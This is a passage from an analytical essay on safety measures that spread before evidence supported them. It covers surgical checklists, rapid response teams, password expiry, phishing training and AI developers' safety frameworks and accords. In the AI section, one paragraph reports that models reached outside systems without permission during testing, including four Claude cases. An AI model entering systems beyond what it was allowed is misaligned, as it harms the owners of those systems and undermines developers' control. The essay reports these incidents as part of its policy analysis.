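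Nurses often ticked every box on the checklist before the surgeon made the first cut. Teams rarely held the discussion meant to end each operation, but it was always ticked on the forms that nurses showed the researchers. A nurse who left a box empty might have to explain it to a manager, or receive an error notice weeks later about an operation that was hard to remember. Many nurses thought they could not complete the patient's record without answering "yes". They also had no authority over the surgeons who usually led the checklist, some of whom could be hostile when questioned.

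The form was a process measure that no longer reflected what teams did. Facey and colleagues suggest redesigning it so that nurses record each stage separately, or dropping the reporting requirement. Their observations come from one hospital several years after the Ontario study, so they cannot show how often that study's 101 hospitals used the checklist properly. They do show that a hospital can report nearly perfect compliance while its teams routinely leave out part of the checklist.

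In a 2019 debate in the medical journal *BMJ*, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had worked on the 2009 study, argued that the checklist works when hospitals introduce it well. Scotland supported its hospitals carefully during a national safety programme, and deaths after surgery fell by 39%, with no such change among patients who had no operation. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, but not in other hospitals. Haynes and Gawande also objected that the Ontario researchers had looked for effects too soon and had included many minor operations with almost no risk of death.

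The Ontario data partly address this objection. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not statistically significant, and longer comparison periods gave similar results. Better training, which Ontario did not require, could still help.

On the other side of the debate, David Urbach and Justin Dimick thought the favourable results mostly reflected good hospitals rather than the checklist. There was no effect on deaths across South Carolina as a whole. Hospitals that finish a demanding programme probably have better managers and more committed staff, and might have improved without a checklist. Urbach and Dimick also found it implausible that a brief conversation could halve deaths, since most of the checklist's items were already required in modern hospitals and none had been shown to reduce deaths by itself.

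This kind of selection is clear at a Dutch hospital. Teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, and patients in those operations had much lower odds of dying than patients before its introduction. But when teams did not use the checklist at all, the odds were 57% higher than before it was introduced. Skipping a checklist cannot make an operation more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed, so teams probably skipped it in emergencies, which are riskier anyway, and completed it in calmer cases. The Scottish comparison is harder to explain this way because it covers the whole country, but Scotland's programme also included other safety measures.

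If every disappointing result is blamed on poor use, the claim that the checklist works becomes impossible to refute. Researchers could avoid this by defining proper use in advance, observing whether operating teams follow it, and randomly assigning whole hospitals, keeping those that use the checklist badly in the comparison. Urbach and colleagues considered such trials feasible, but Haugen and colleagues pointed out that a country where the checklist is already national policy, such as the United Kingdom, can no longer run one. The checklist had spread so quickly that researchers there had no hospitals without it left for comparison.

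On the evidence, the checklist is unlikely to halve deaths in ordinary use. It may well prevent some complications, especially where teams receive training, and requiring hospitals to report compliance is a poor substitute for that training. Both sides in the 2019 debate wanted hospitals to keep using the checklist. Urbach and Dimick cited better teamwork, greater involvement of nurses and higher staff satisfaction. These are real benefits, but governments had made the checklist compulsory for other reasons.

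### Rapid response teams

Patients whose hearts stop on an ordinary ward have often received treatment too late. A hospital with a rapid response team gives ward staff a list of warning signs, such as a dangerous change in breathing or blood pressure, and asks them to call the team as soon as they see one. Doctors and nurses with intensive care skills then come to the bedside.

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the best-known trial, which randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce a team (12) or to continue as before (11). Over six months, the combined total of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly between the groups.

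Both groups had improved. According to *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls*, a study of one Australian hospital that also discusses the trial, cardiac arrests fell by about 29% and unexpected deaths by about 32%. The teams may have been useless, but the investigators listed other explanations. Hospitals may have needed more than a year to learn the system, and in the comparison hospitals the existing cardiac arrest team often did the same job informally. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, a commentary on the trial, adds that ward staff called the new team for only a minority of the patients who met the criteria for calling it.

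Hospitals adopted the teams anyway. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit then led by the paediatrician Donald Berwick, made them one of six measures in its 100,000 Lives Campaign, which more than 3,000 American hospitals joined. After 18 months the institute announced that the campaign had saved 122,300 lives. That total covered all six measures, so it did not show how many lives the teams had saved.

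*Rapid response teams* (Winters, Pham and Pronovost, 2006) reviewed the published evidence and found it generally poor and inconclusive. Berwick (2008) replied that sceptics had seized on the trial and a few other inconclusive experiments, while refusing to count the large and growing experience of hospitals that had adapted the teams to their own needs. Results in the trial varied so much between hospitals that its confidence interval was about 80% as wide as the total rate of events, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

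Berwick was right that the trial had not shown the teams to be useless, but it did show why hospitals' own experience can mislead. The 11 hospitals without new teams also improved. If they had introduced teams that year, each could sincerely have credited the teams with the improvement. Hundreds of such reports would not have corrected the error, because most could have reflected the same general trend.

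By 2020 the *Making Healthcare Safer* reviewers had found moderate evidence that rapid response teams reduce cardiac arrests, but not that they reduce deaths. In the 2024 edition, Bass and colleagues examined four reviews and 19 other studies. They concluded that the teams may greatly reduce both arrests and deaths, but graded the strength of evidence as low because the studies had serious methodological weaknesses. Harmful events linked to the teams seemed infrequent. The expert panel, including Peter Pronovost, who had been sceptical in 2006, encouraged hospitals to have such teams.

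The panel's reasons included the teams' potential to save lives and their wide adoption by hospitals. The second reason is circular if hospitals adopted the teams because the campaign and earlier lists recommended them. Wide use shows that hospitals can run such teams, but it is very weak evidence that the teams save lives.

Early adoption now looks defensible. Patients can die when their decline goes unnoticed, the proposed remedy had a clear rationale, and the trial did not rule out a large benefit. A hospital that waited for strong evidence would still be waiting after nearly 20 years. But the campaign could have produced better evidence if its organisers had randomly chosen which of the 3,000 hospitals started first, as the Norwegian and Toronto researchers did with a handful of departments. They could then have compared early starters with late ones without making any hospital wait long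 for a team.

### Central-line infection bundles

Bundles against central-line infections had stronger evidence from the start. A central line is a catheter that runs into a large vein, and bacteria on it can cause a deadly blood infection. Research supported each clinical step in the programme that Pronovost led in 103 American intensive care units, and infections there fell sharply. Such bundles were among the strongly encouraged practices on the 2013 list. Bass and colleagues still count the fall in these infections among the field's hard-won gains, although the COVID-19 pandemic reversed some of it.

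When England tried to repeat the programme, units that had not yet joined improved about as much as those that had. This casts doubt on what the training and checklists added, but not necessarily on the clinical steps. A repository that lists "the central-line bundle" as a single practice may present all of these as equally well supported.

The programme's success also seems to have helped a different checklist spread. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* says that the province's health ministry noticed Pronovost's results before it required surgical checklists. The two checklists had little in common beyond their format. Pronovost's reminded staff of specific steps to prevent one kind of infection, which a laboratory can detect, while the surgical checklist aimed to improve communication during every kind of operation.

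### How typical these cases are

A medical reversal occurs when better research contradicts an established practice. Well-known examples cannot show how often this happens, because people write more about disputed practices. The *Making Healthcare Safer* series provides a rough check on the frequency, since its reviewers choose topics for their importance and sometimes return to old ones.

The first round of the 2024 edition re-examined all or part of four of the 22 practices that the 2013 panel had encouraged. Rapid response teams, surgical report cards and computerised drug ordering kept a favourable rating. The reviewers this time assessed computerised ordering together with software that checks prescriptions. Support was weaker for the fourth practice, barrier precautions. The reviewers found mixed evidence for isolating patients who carry drug-resistant bacteria and only a small effect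 from requiring gloves for every patient.

None of the four was a clear reversal, but four is a very small sample. Even if half of the 22 practices were useless, four chosen at random would all be useful about 4.5% of the time. The four were also not chosen at random. Chlorhexidine was on the 2013 list as part of a bundle, and this round did not cover it.

Of the 13 topics in that round, sepsis prediction tools come closest to a reversal, because newer studies of adults did not confirm the benefits found in 2020. Weak or mixed evidence was much more common. For example, the reviewers could not tell whether limiting doctors' working hours makes patients safer, even after more than two decades of interest in the question. The surgical checklist and rapid response teams are probably more typical than chlorhexidine, because hospitals have used them for many years and researchers still disagree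 about how many lives they save.

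## Cybersecurity measures tested after they had spread

Computer break-ins are harder to count than hospital deaths, because a company may not know that somebody has broken in, and may prefer to keep quiet if it finds out. Incomplete records can make a good measure look bad. For example, a company that buys better monitoring software will probably discover more break-ins, even if the software makes them rarer.

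Attackers also respond to what defenders do. Suppose 100 similar companies suffer 20 break-ins a year between them, and half of the companies add a new login check. If the attackers turn to easier targets, the companies with the check might suffer five break-ins and the others 15. A researcher who compared the two groups would find two-thirds fewer break-ins with the check, although the total had not changed. If the remaining companies also added the check, the benefit could disappear. A useful measure can also look ineffective. A company that blocks one way into its network may see no fall in break-ins because attackers use another, yet it may need to block both.

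Under premise 3, a practice that fails stays on a list when harm is rare or hard to trace. Security is a particularly hard case because people can interpret almost any result as support for a measure. They can take a year without a break-in as proof that the measure works, and a break-in as proof that the company needs more of it.

### Whether evidence can remove a security measure

Herley (2016) argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security. To refute it, someone would have to identify a system that is secure without the measure. Nobody can do this, because a break-in shows that a system was insecure, but years without one do not show that it is secure, since a break-in may still come. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but an expert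 who considers such passwords unsafe can reply that nobody has guessed it yet.

By contrast, a single successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is sufficient. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends developing security claims through counterexamples, much as scientists develop theories. But if Herley is right, each new attack can justify adding a measure while nothing justifies removing one, so useless measures accumulate. The full list may even become impossible to follow. For example, memorising a different random password of moderate strength for each of 100 accounts would mean memorising as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

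Most practitioners make the weaker claim that a measure improves security, and a study that finds no difference between users and non-users may not settle whether it does. The measure may be a backup that matters only when other defenses fail. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack, like surgery on the wrong part of the body, may be too rare for a study to detect a difference.

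Herley proposes that people who recommend a measure state the conditions under which it should make a visible difference. "Security is better if people change their passwords regularly" includes no such condition, but researchers can check a more specific claim, such as "Regular changes lock out an intruder who has stolen an old password."

The logic is sound, but it does not rule out measuring outcomes. Doctors cannot prove that a patient will never have a heart attack, so they count heart attacks over a fixed period. Security researchers can count stolen accounts in the same way, and Herley accepts that claims about such counts are testable. The remaining difficulties are practical and vary a good deal between measures. Herley also wrote that no possible observation could justify dropping a countermeasure, yet a year later the US government's standards agency withdrew its support for regular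 password changes, one of the paper's own examples.

### Forced password changes

For decades, many organisations made their staff choose a new password every few months. In 1985 the US Department of Defense recommended that nobody keep a password for more than a year, and the payment card industry's security standard later set a limit of 90 days. Regular password changes were meant to give attackers less time to guess a password and to lock out anyone who had already stolen one.

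Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot (2015) examined the first benefit in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies*. A simple case shows why it is small. Suppose a password is random and an attacker can try every possibility in a year. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to succeed. If the user picks a new random password every three months, the attacker can try a quarter of the possibilities before each change, and the chance of success over the year is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%. Even constant changes would only reduce it to about 63%.

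Forced password changes do almost nothing to stop a slower attacker. An attacker who can try a tenth of the possible passwords in a year has a 10% chance of success without changes and a 9.6% chance with quarterly ones. Adding one random lowercase letter to the password would cut the chance to about 0.4%. Chiasson and van Oorschot concluded that the benefit of forced changes was minor at best, and questionable given the drawbacks.

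Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter had tested the second benefit in 2010, using old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina. Users there had to change their password every three months, and many made small changes, such as raising a number at the end by one. The researchers wrote a program that takes an old password and tries the most likely replacements. For 17% of accounts, it found the next password in fewer than five guesses, a number many login pages would allow. An attacker who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords can make far more guesses, and in that situation the program found 41% of new passwords within three seconds.

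None of this research counted break-ins. Like the study of Take 5 cards, it examined the steps by which the measure was supposed to work. Forced changes still had some value, since most accounts withstood the first few guesses. But a thief who has held a password for weeks has often had time to do the damage, and every user has to spend time on the changes. If 10,000 employees each spend ten minutes on a new password four times a year, including the time lost when they forget it, they use nearly 6,700 hours a year.

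In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised organisations not to require periodic password changes. The 2025 revision of its guidelines prohibits anyone who follows them from requiring such changes. Both versions require a change when there is evidence that somebody has compromised the password. Microsoft dropped forced periodic changes from its recommended Windows settings in 2019.

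Other repositories have been slower to change. The payment card standard still requires companies to change passwords every 90 days where a password is the only protection, unless they continuously analyse the security of their accounts. A company that handles card payments may therefore keep the routine to satisfy its auditors, even though NIST recommends against it.

Evidence can apparently help remove a security measure even if no trial has counted break-ins. But NIST did not change its advice until seven years after Zhang and colleagues published their results, and more than 30 years after the Department of Defense's guideline.

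### Trials of phishing training

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into opening a harmful link or file, or into typing their password on a fake website. Many organisations train their staff against phishing once a year and also test them with fake phishing emails. In embedded training, anyone who clicks on a fake email goes straight to a page of advice.

Organisations often have little choice about providing security training. US law requires it of health care organisations, and the Department of Health and Human Services recommends monthly phishing tests for all but the small ones. Early laboratory studies and modest field experiments found that training helped, but the results of larger trials have been much less encouraging.

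Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian health system. Over eight months of tests in 2023, it sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message. On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made a much larger difference:

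| Subject of the fake email | Control group | Four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% clicked | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The average improvement was statistically significant but would rarely stop an attacker who needs only one click. Across the trial's ten emails, an average of just under 14% of the control group clicked. If an attacker sends such an email to 20 employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95%. Lowering each employee's chance of clicking by 1.7 percentage points reduces this to about 92%.

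The effect was likely small in part because few people took the training. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the lower odds, because employees who completed a session on a static page did no better than those who left it unfinished.

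Ho and colleagues also examined the health system's compulsory annual course. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. Earlier studies found that knowledge from such training fades within months, so the course probably had little effect on clicking. That would be a means–ends gap. But nobody was exempt from the course, so this comparison could not have detected a benefit that lasted all year.

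An earlier trial suggested that training could backfire. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2021) sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page whenever they fell for an email. A specialist firm had designed the page according to published best practices. The employees who were shown the page clicked 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for the other half.

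False assurance may explain the increase. In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 people completed the survey, so it is weak evidence. Employees could also leave the page without reading it, and the trial did not test compulsory training.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of the advice from that of the reminder that comes with it. They sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some of those who fell for one saw the usual training page. Others received only an email, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received neither. Among employees who fell for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three,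 compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who received the warning.

The researchers concluded that the benefit came from the reminder rather than from the advice, which employees rarely read. This is plausible, but those percentages represent about ten people in the control group, one in the training group and two in the warning group. The warning was also a threat, so the trial does not show whether employees had remembered the danger or were worried about their manager.

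Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested training that employees at an American financial technology company had to complete before they received a fake email. Among trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones. This result is too imprecise to support the title. Only 462 of the 12,511 employees were untrained, because the company had to train most of its staff to meet its compliance obligations. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 percentage points fewer clicks with training to 3.5 points more, so the trial could have missed a benefit as large as the one in San Diego. As with the surgical checklist in Britain, requiring the practice made it harder to evaluate.

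### The case for training

Companies that sell training dispute these findings. In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value*, Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, which supplied the annual course in San Diego, called such studies limited and objected that they never run the training as KnowBe4 recommends. In *Why Security Awareness Training Is Effective in Reducing Cybersecurity Risk*, Grimes (2023) wrote that about a third of an average new customer's staff will click on a phishing email, and that this falls to around 5% within a year of training and tests.

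A fall that large would be very valuable if the training caused it, but the figures do not compare trained staff with untrained staff. In San Diego, the share of people who clicked ranged from under 2% to over 30% depending on the email, so a company could produce the same fall by sending emails that were easier to spot as phishing later in the year. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) also found that employees clicked less often over time, but a trend alone cannot show why.

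Ordinary company records are hard to interpret because employees receive the training only if they click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 rounds of fake phishing emails sent to 19,341 employees of a research university. Those who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. The researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking again by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Some designs, including pages that urged employees to report suspicious emails, largely removed this effect, so better training may be possible.

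Grimes may therefore be right that the trials tested poor versions of training. But his defence, like the similar one made for the surgical checklist, cannot be refuted unless somebody defines proper training in advance. KnowBe4 is well placed to settle the question, since it has about 70,000 corporate customers and could ask a few hundred of them to delay training for a randomly chosen half of their staff.

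A security manager can reasonably keep some training in the meantime. UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, and its filters block half of them. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) estimates that roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still reach staff, even with a 99.9% success rate. Scott Currie, the health system's head of information security, relies on both technology and training.

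An organisation may also keep a course because insurers or regulators require it. In the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*, Grant Ho attributes annual training largely to such requirements and considers it probably poor value in its current form. A course that staff take mainly to satisfy an insurer is a safety ritual, even if it prevents a few clicks on phishing links.

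### Long lists of security advice

Even if most measures on a list help a little, nobody can follow hundreds of them. In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Elissa Redmiles and colleagues (2020) identified 374 separate pieces of advice in 1,264 documents for ordinary computer users and asked 41 security professionals to assess them. The professionals considered 89% of the advice effective and, between them, placed 118 items among the top five things a user should do.

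This fits Herley's argument, because experts without measured effects to compare can only compare their assumptions. The professionals may well be right that most of the advice works, but a user who has time for only five measures gets very little help when 118 are placed in the top five.

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Corey Angst and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. They found that having more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology was more effective in hospitals the researchers classed as substantive adopters, which integrate it into their daily work, than in symbolic adopters, which adopt it mainly for appearances.

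The study is unusual in linking ceremonial compliance to actual harm, but the link is indirect. The researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from characteristics such as size, age and ownership, without observing how staff used the technology. Small hospitals may have had more breaches for other reasons, such as a shortage of specialists. Hospitals with better technology may also have detected breaches that others missed, which would hide some of the technology's benefit.

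Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour reached a similar conclusion in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, the 2024 review of 18 studies. Reducing the number of systems attackers can reach from the internet was consistently the most effective measure, followed by installing security updates promptly. How well an organisation carried out a measure mattered more than whether it had the measure. Woods and Seymour therefore doubted that laws requiring particular controls would reduce risk much. A law can easily require an update policy, but the benefit depends on how fast staff install the updates.

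A short list may be easier to carry out well. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, certifies organisations that have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, defences against malware, and prompt updates. Researchers at Lancaster University examined 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that these controls would at least partly protect against nearly all of them.

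The government also reports that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. This figure measures outcomes, but organisations choose whether to seek certification, and those that do probably have better-run computer systems already. The hospitals that completed South Carolina's surgical checklist programme were self-selected in a similar way. Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference, so the scheme probably reduces claims, though by less than 92%.

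### Measures with good support

Some measures have much stronger evidence than phishing training, including multi-factor authentication, which asks for something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) estimated that it reduced the risk of an account being compromised by about 99%, and by almost as much when the password had already leaked. The people who used it may have been more careful than others, and attackers may have moved on to easier accounts, but neither is likely to explain a hundredfold difference. Microsoft could measure the effect because it sees attacks on an enormous number of accounts, which a company protecting only its own staff cannot.

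Woods and Seymour found less consistent benefits for whole organisations, partly because many protect only some of their accounts. If a company adds the extra step to 95 of its 100 accounts, an attacker can still try the other five. Some second factors work better than others. A criminal can trick an employee into typing a code on a fake website, but a physical security key responds only to the genuine site. Similarly, a password manager fills in a password only at the right address. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money would probably gain more from such tools than from training, although the tools can be awkward to use.

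The 2021 trial by Lain and colleagues that found training harmful also tested warnings at the top of suspicious emails. Employees clicked on 10.1% of the fake emails without a warning and 3.6% of those with a short one. A more detailed warning was not significantly more effective. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use, because the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails. A real filter would also flag harmless messages, and employees might learn to ignore the warnings.

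The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they kept using it throughout the 15 months. Lain and colleagues estimated that if a phishing email reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. Security staff could then block the email before most recipients had opened it. Although 21,000 employees had the button, software sorted most of their reports and left about one and a half a day for people to check.

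## How safety practices spread among AI developers

An AI safety practice needs to reach only about a dozen companies to cover most of the field, whereas surgical checklists had to reach thousands of hospitals before they became routine. The safety framework reached that many companies in little more than two years. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. AI companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would write their own, and 20 companies eventually signed up. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now build on the idea, as does a European code of practice.

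Safety frameworks spread before anyone could measure whether they prevent harm. The harms they target, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, are so rare that a few years without one are very weak evidence that the frameworks work.

### How the safety framework spread

Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as an example from which other companies might draw inspiration, and hoped that sharing its experience would help establish best practices across the industry. Many companies did model their frameworks on it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

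The non-profit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made copying easier. It collects the companies' policies on one website, advises developers and publishes example drafts. METR's *Published company policies* describes the drafts as illustrative and says that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it, but a company that needs a framework quickly can still start from the drafts.

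METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine elements that the policies share, including plans for outside oversight and regular updates. Most of the policies cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. But Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use, while xAI and Magic rely more than most on numerical test scores.

The timing suggests that government pressure mattered at least as much as imitation. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, and the Seoul signatories had promised to publish theirs by a summit in Paris that February. A deadline explains this rush better than gradual copying does, though companies could still look to earlier frameworks when deciding what to write. Only about twelve companies had published one by late 2025,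 so around eight of the 20 signatories had apparently missed the deadline.

### Industry bodies and shared experts

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The Forum has published its own account of what the frameworks have in common, along with the testing advice described earlier.

Three of its founders now want a stronger body. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to run it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be modelled on FINRA, a private organisation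 that regulates American brokerage firms. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had yet explained how it would enforce these standards.

The companies had first wanted the government to take part. Li Jia (李佳) writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, that this plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The authority would also specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, which could make an untested promise harder to drop. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical and said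 companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation.

Many experts advise several of these bodies. METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and the new authority's planners have considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the think tank CSIS, attributes much of their similarity to the involvement of the same people and companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a strict California bill, then chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University was vice-chair of another working group on the code and co-wrote a report that California's governor had commissioned to guide later laws. The same few companies gave their views on all the rules.

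This is what normative pressure would look like, in which a profession carries its idea of proper practice from place to place. Nine documents that recommend a safety framework are not nine independent judgements that frameworks work, though the experts may well be right, since they have studied the problem longer than most lawmakers.

### Laws and the White House accord

CSIS found the same four duties for developers in all the rules it compared: writing a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing their models' risks and reducing those risks. The state laws that passed stayed close to what companies were already doing. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the later state bills left out this "kill switch".

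Governments and developers influenced each other. By the time governments told developers to have frameworks, developers had already shown them what a framework looked like. Edelman's research on American employment law similarly found that employers influenced what counted as compliance.

The rules differ most on outside checks. The dates below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and CSIS and news reports.

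| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Required, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or no suitable evaluator is available |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used any |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Optional, with the same disclosure |
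| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Companies to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

California and New York lawmakers had both included compulsory outside checks in earlier drafts and then removed them.

These laws also give companies a reason to promise less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The fines discourage empty promises, but a cautious lawyer may make the promises vaguer in response. Anthropic now covers its legal duties in a separate document, which may leave it freer to be ambitious in its voluntary policy.

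On paper, the White House accord goes further than most of the laws. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it and agreed to meet regularly to set best practices. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

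In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company can meet every December deadline by appointing the team and the auditor and announcing a plan.

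One part of the accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not enter other organisations' systems without permission. It responds to observed failures. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had done so without permission. These failures were neither rare nor hard to trace, so they are not the kind that Premise 3 describes. They led developers to add a precaution within months, but they are not an example of developers dropping one.

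### Precautions that depend on rivals

A developer that holds back a model while its rivals release theirs may lose customers without making anyone safer. Several frameworks therefore let a company relax its precautions if competitors don't match them.

Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's version of this clause became broader. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it applied if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent precautions. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some precautions would be worth much less if other developers did not adopt them. In April 2025 OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The companies may have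 copied one another, but they also faced the same competitive problem.

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose six developers use the same precaution, and each has an independent 10% chance of dropping it this year. If they all follow the first to drop it, there is about a 47% chance that none of them will be using it by the end of the year. Real clauses about competitors are looser than this, because they allow a company to relax a precaution but don't require it to. In its clause, Anthropic also said it would make a case to the US government for regulation.

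In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if they were not ready. The 2026 version argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

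The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved strong protection against model theft by governments from its commitments to its recommendations. It kept its existing precautions and promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but came to view the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better to admit this than to keep a promise that nobody would carry out. If they are right, the old promise was partly ceremonial. They still believe it had some value, because breaking it openly would have damaged the company's reputation and perhaps led governments to intervene. They also worry that companies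 that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. The April 2026 version says the company remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Version 3.4, from July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

One commitment in the February version could raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's precaution works significantly better than its own, and could introduce it for about the same cost as the rival or less, it will make a significant effort to match it. Haunschild found that uncertain firms tend to copy common practices rather than those that have produced good results. Under this commitment, Anthropic would copy practices because of their results, but it can do so only if somebody has measured those results.

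### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion:

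| Part of the framework | Median company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and decision-making | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

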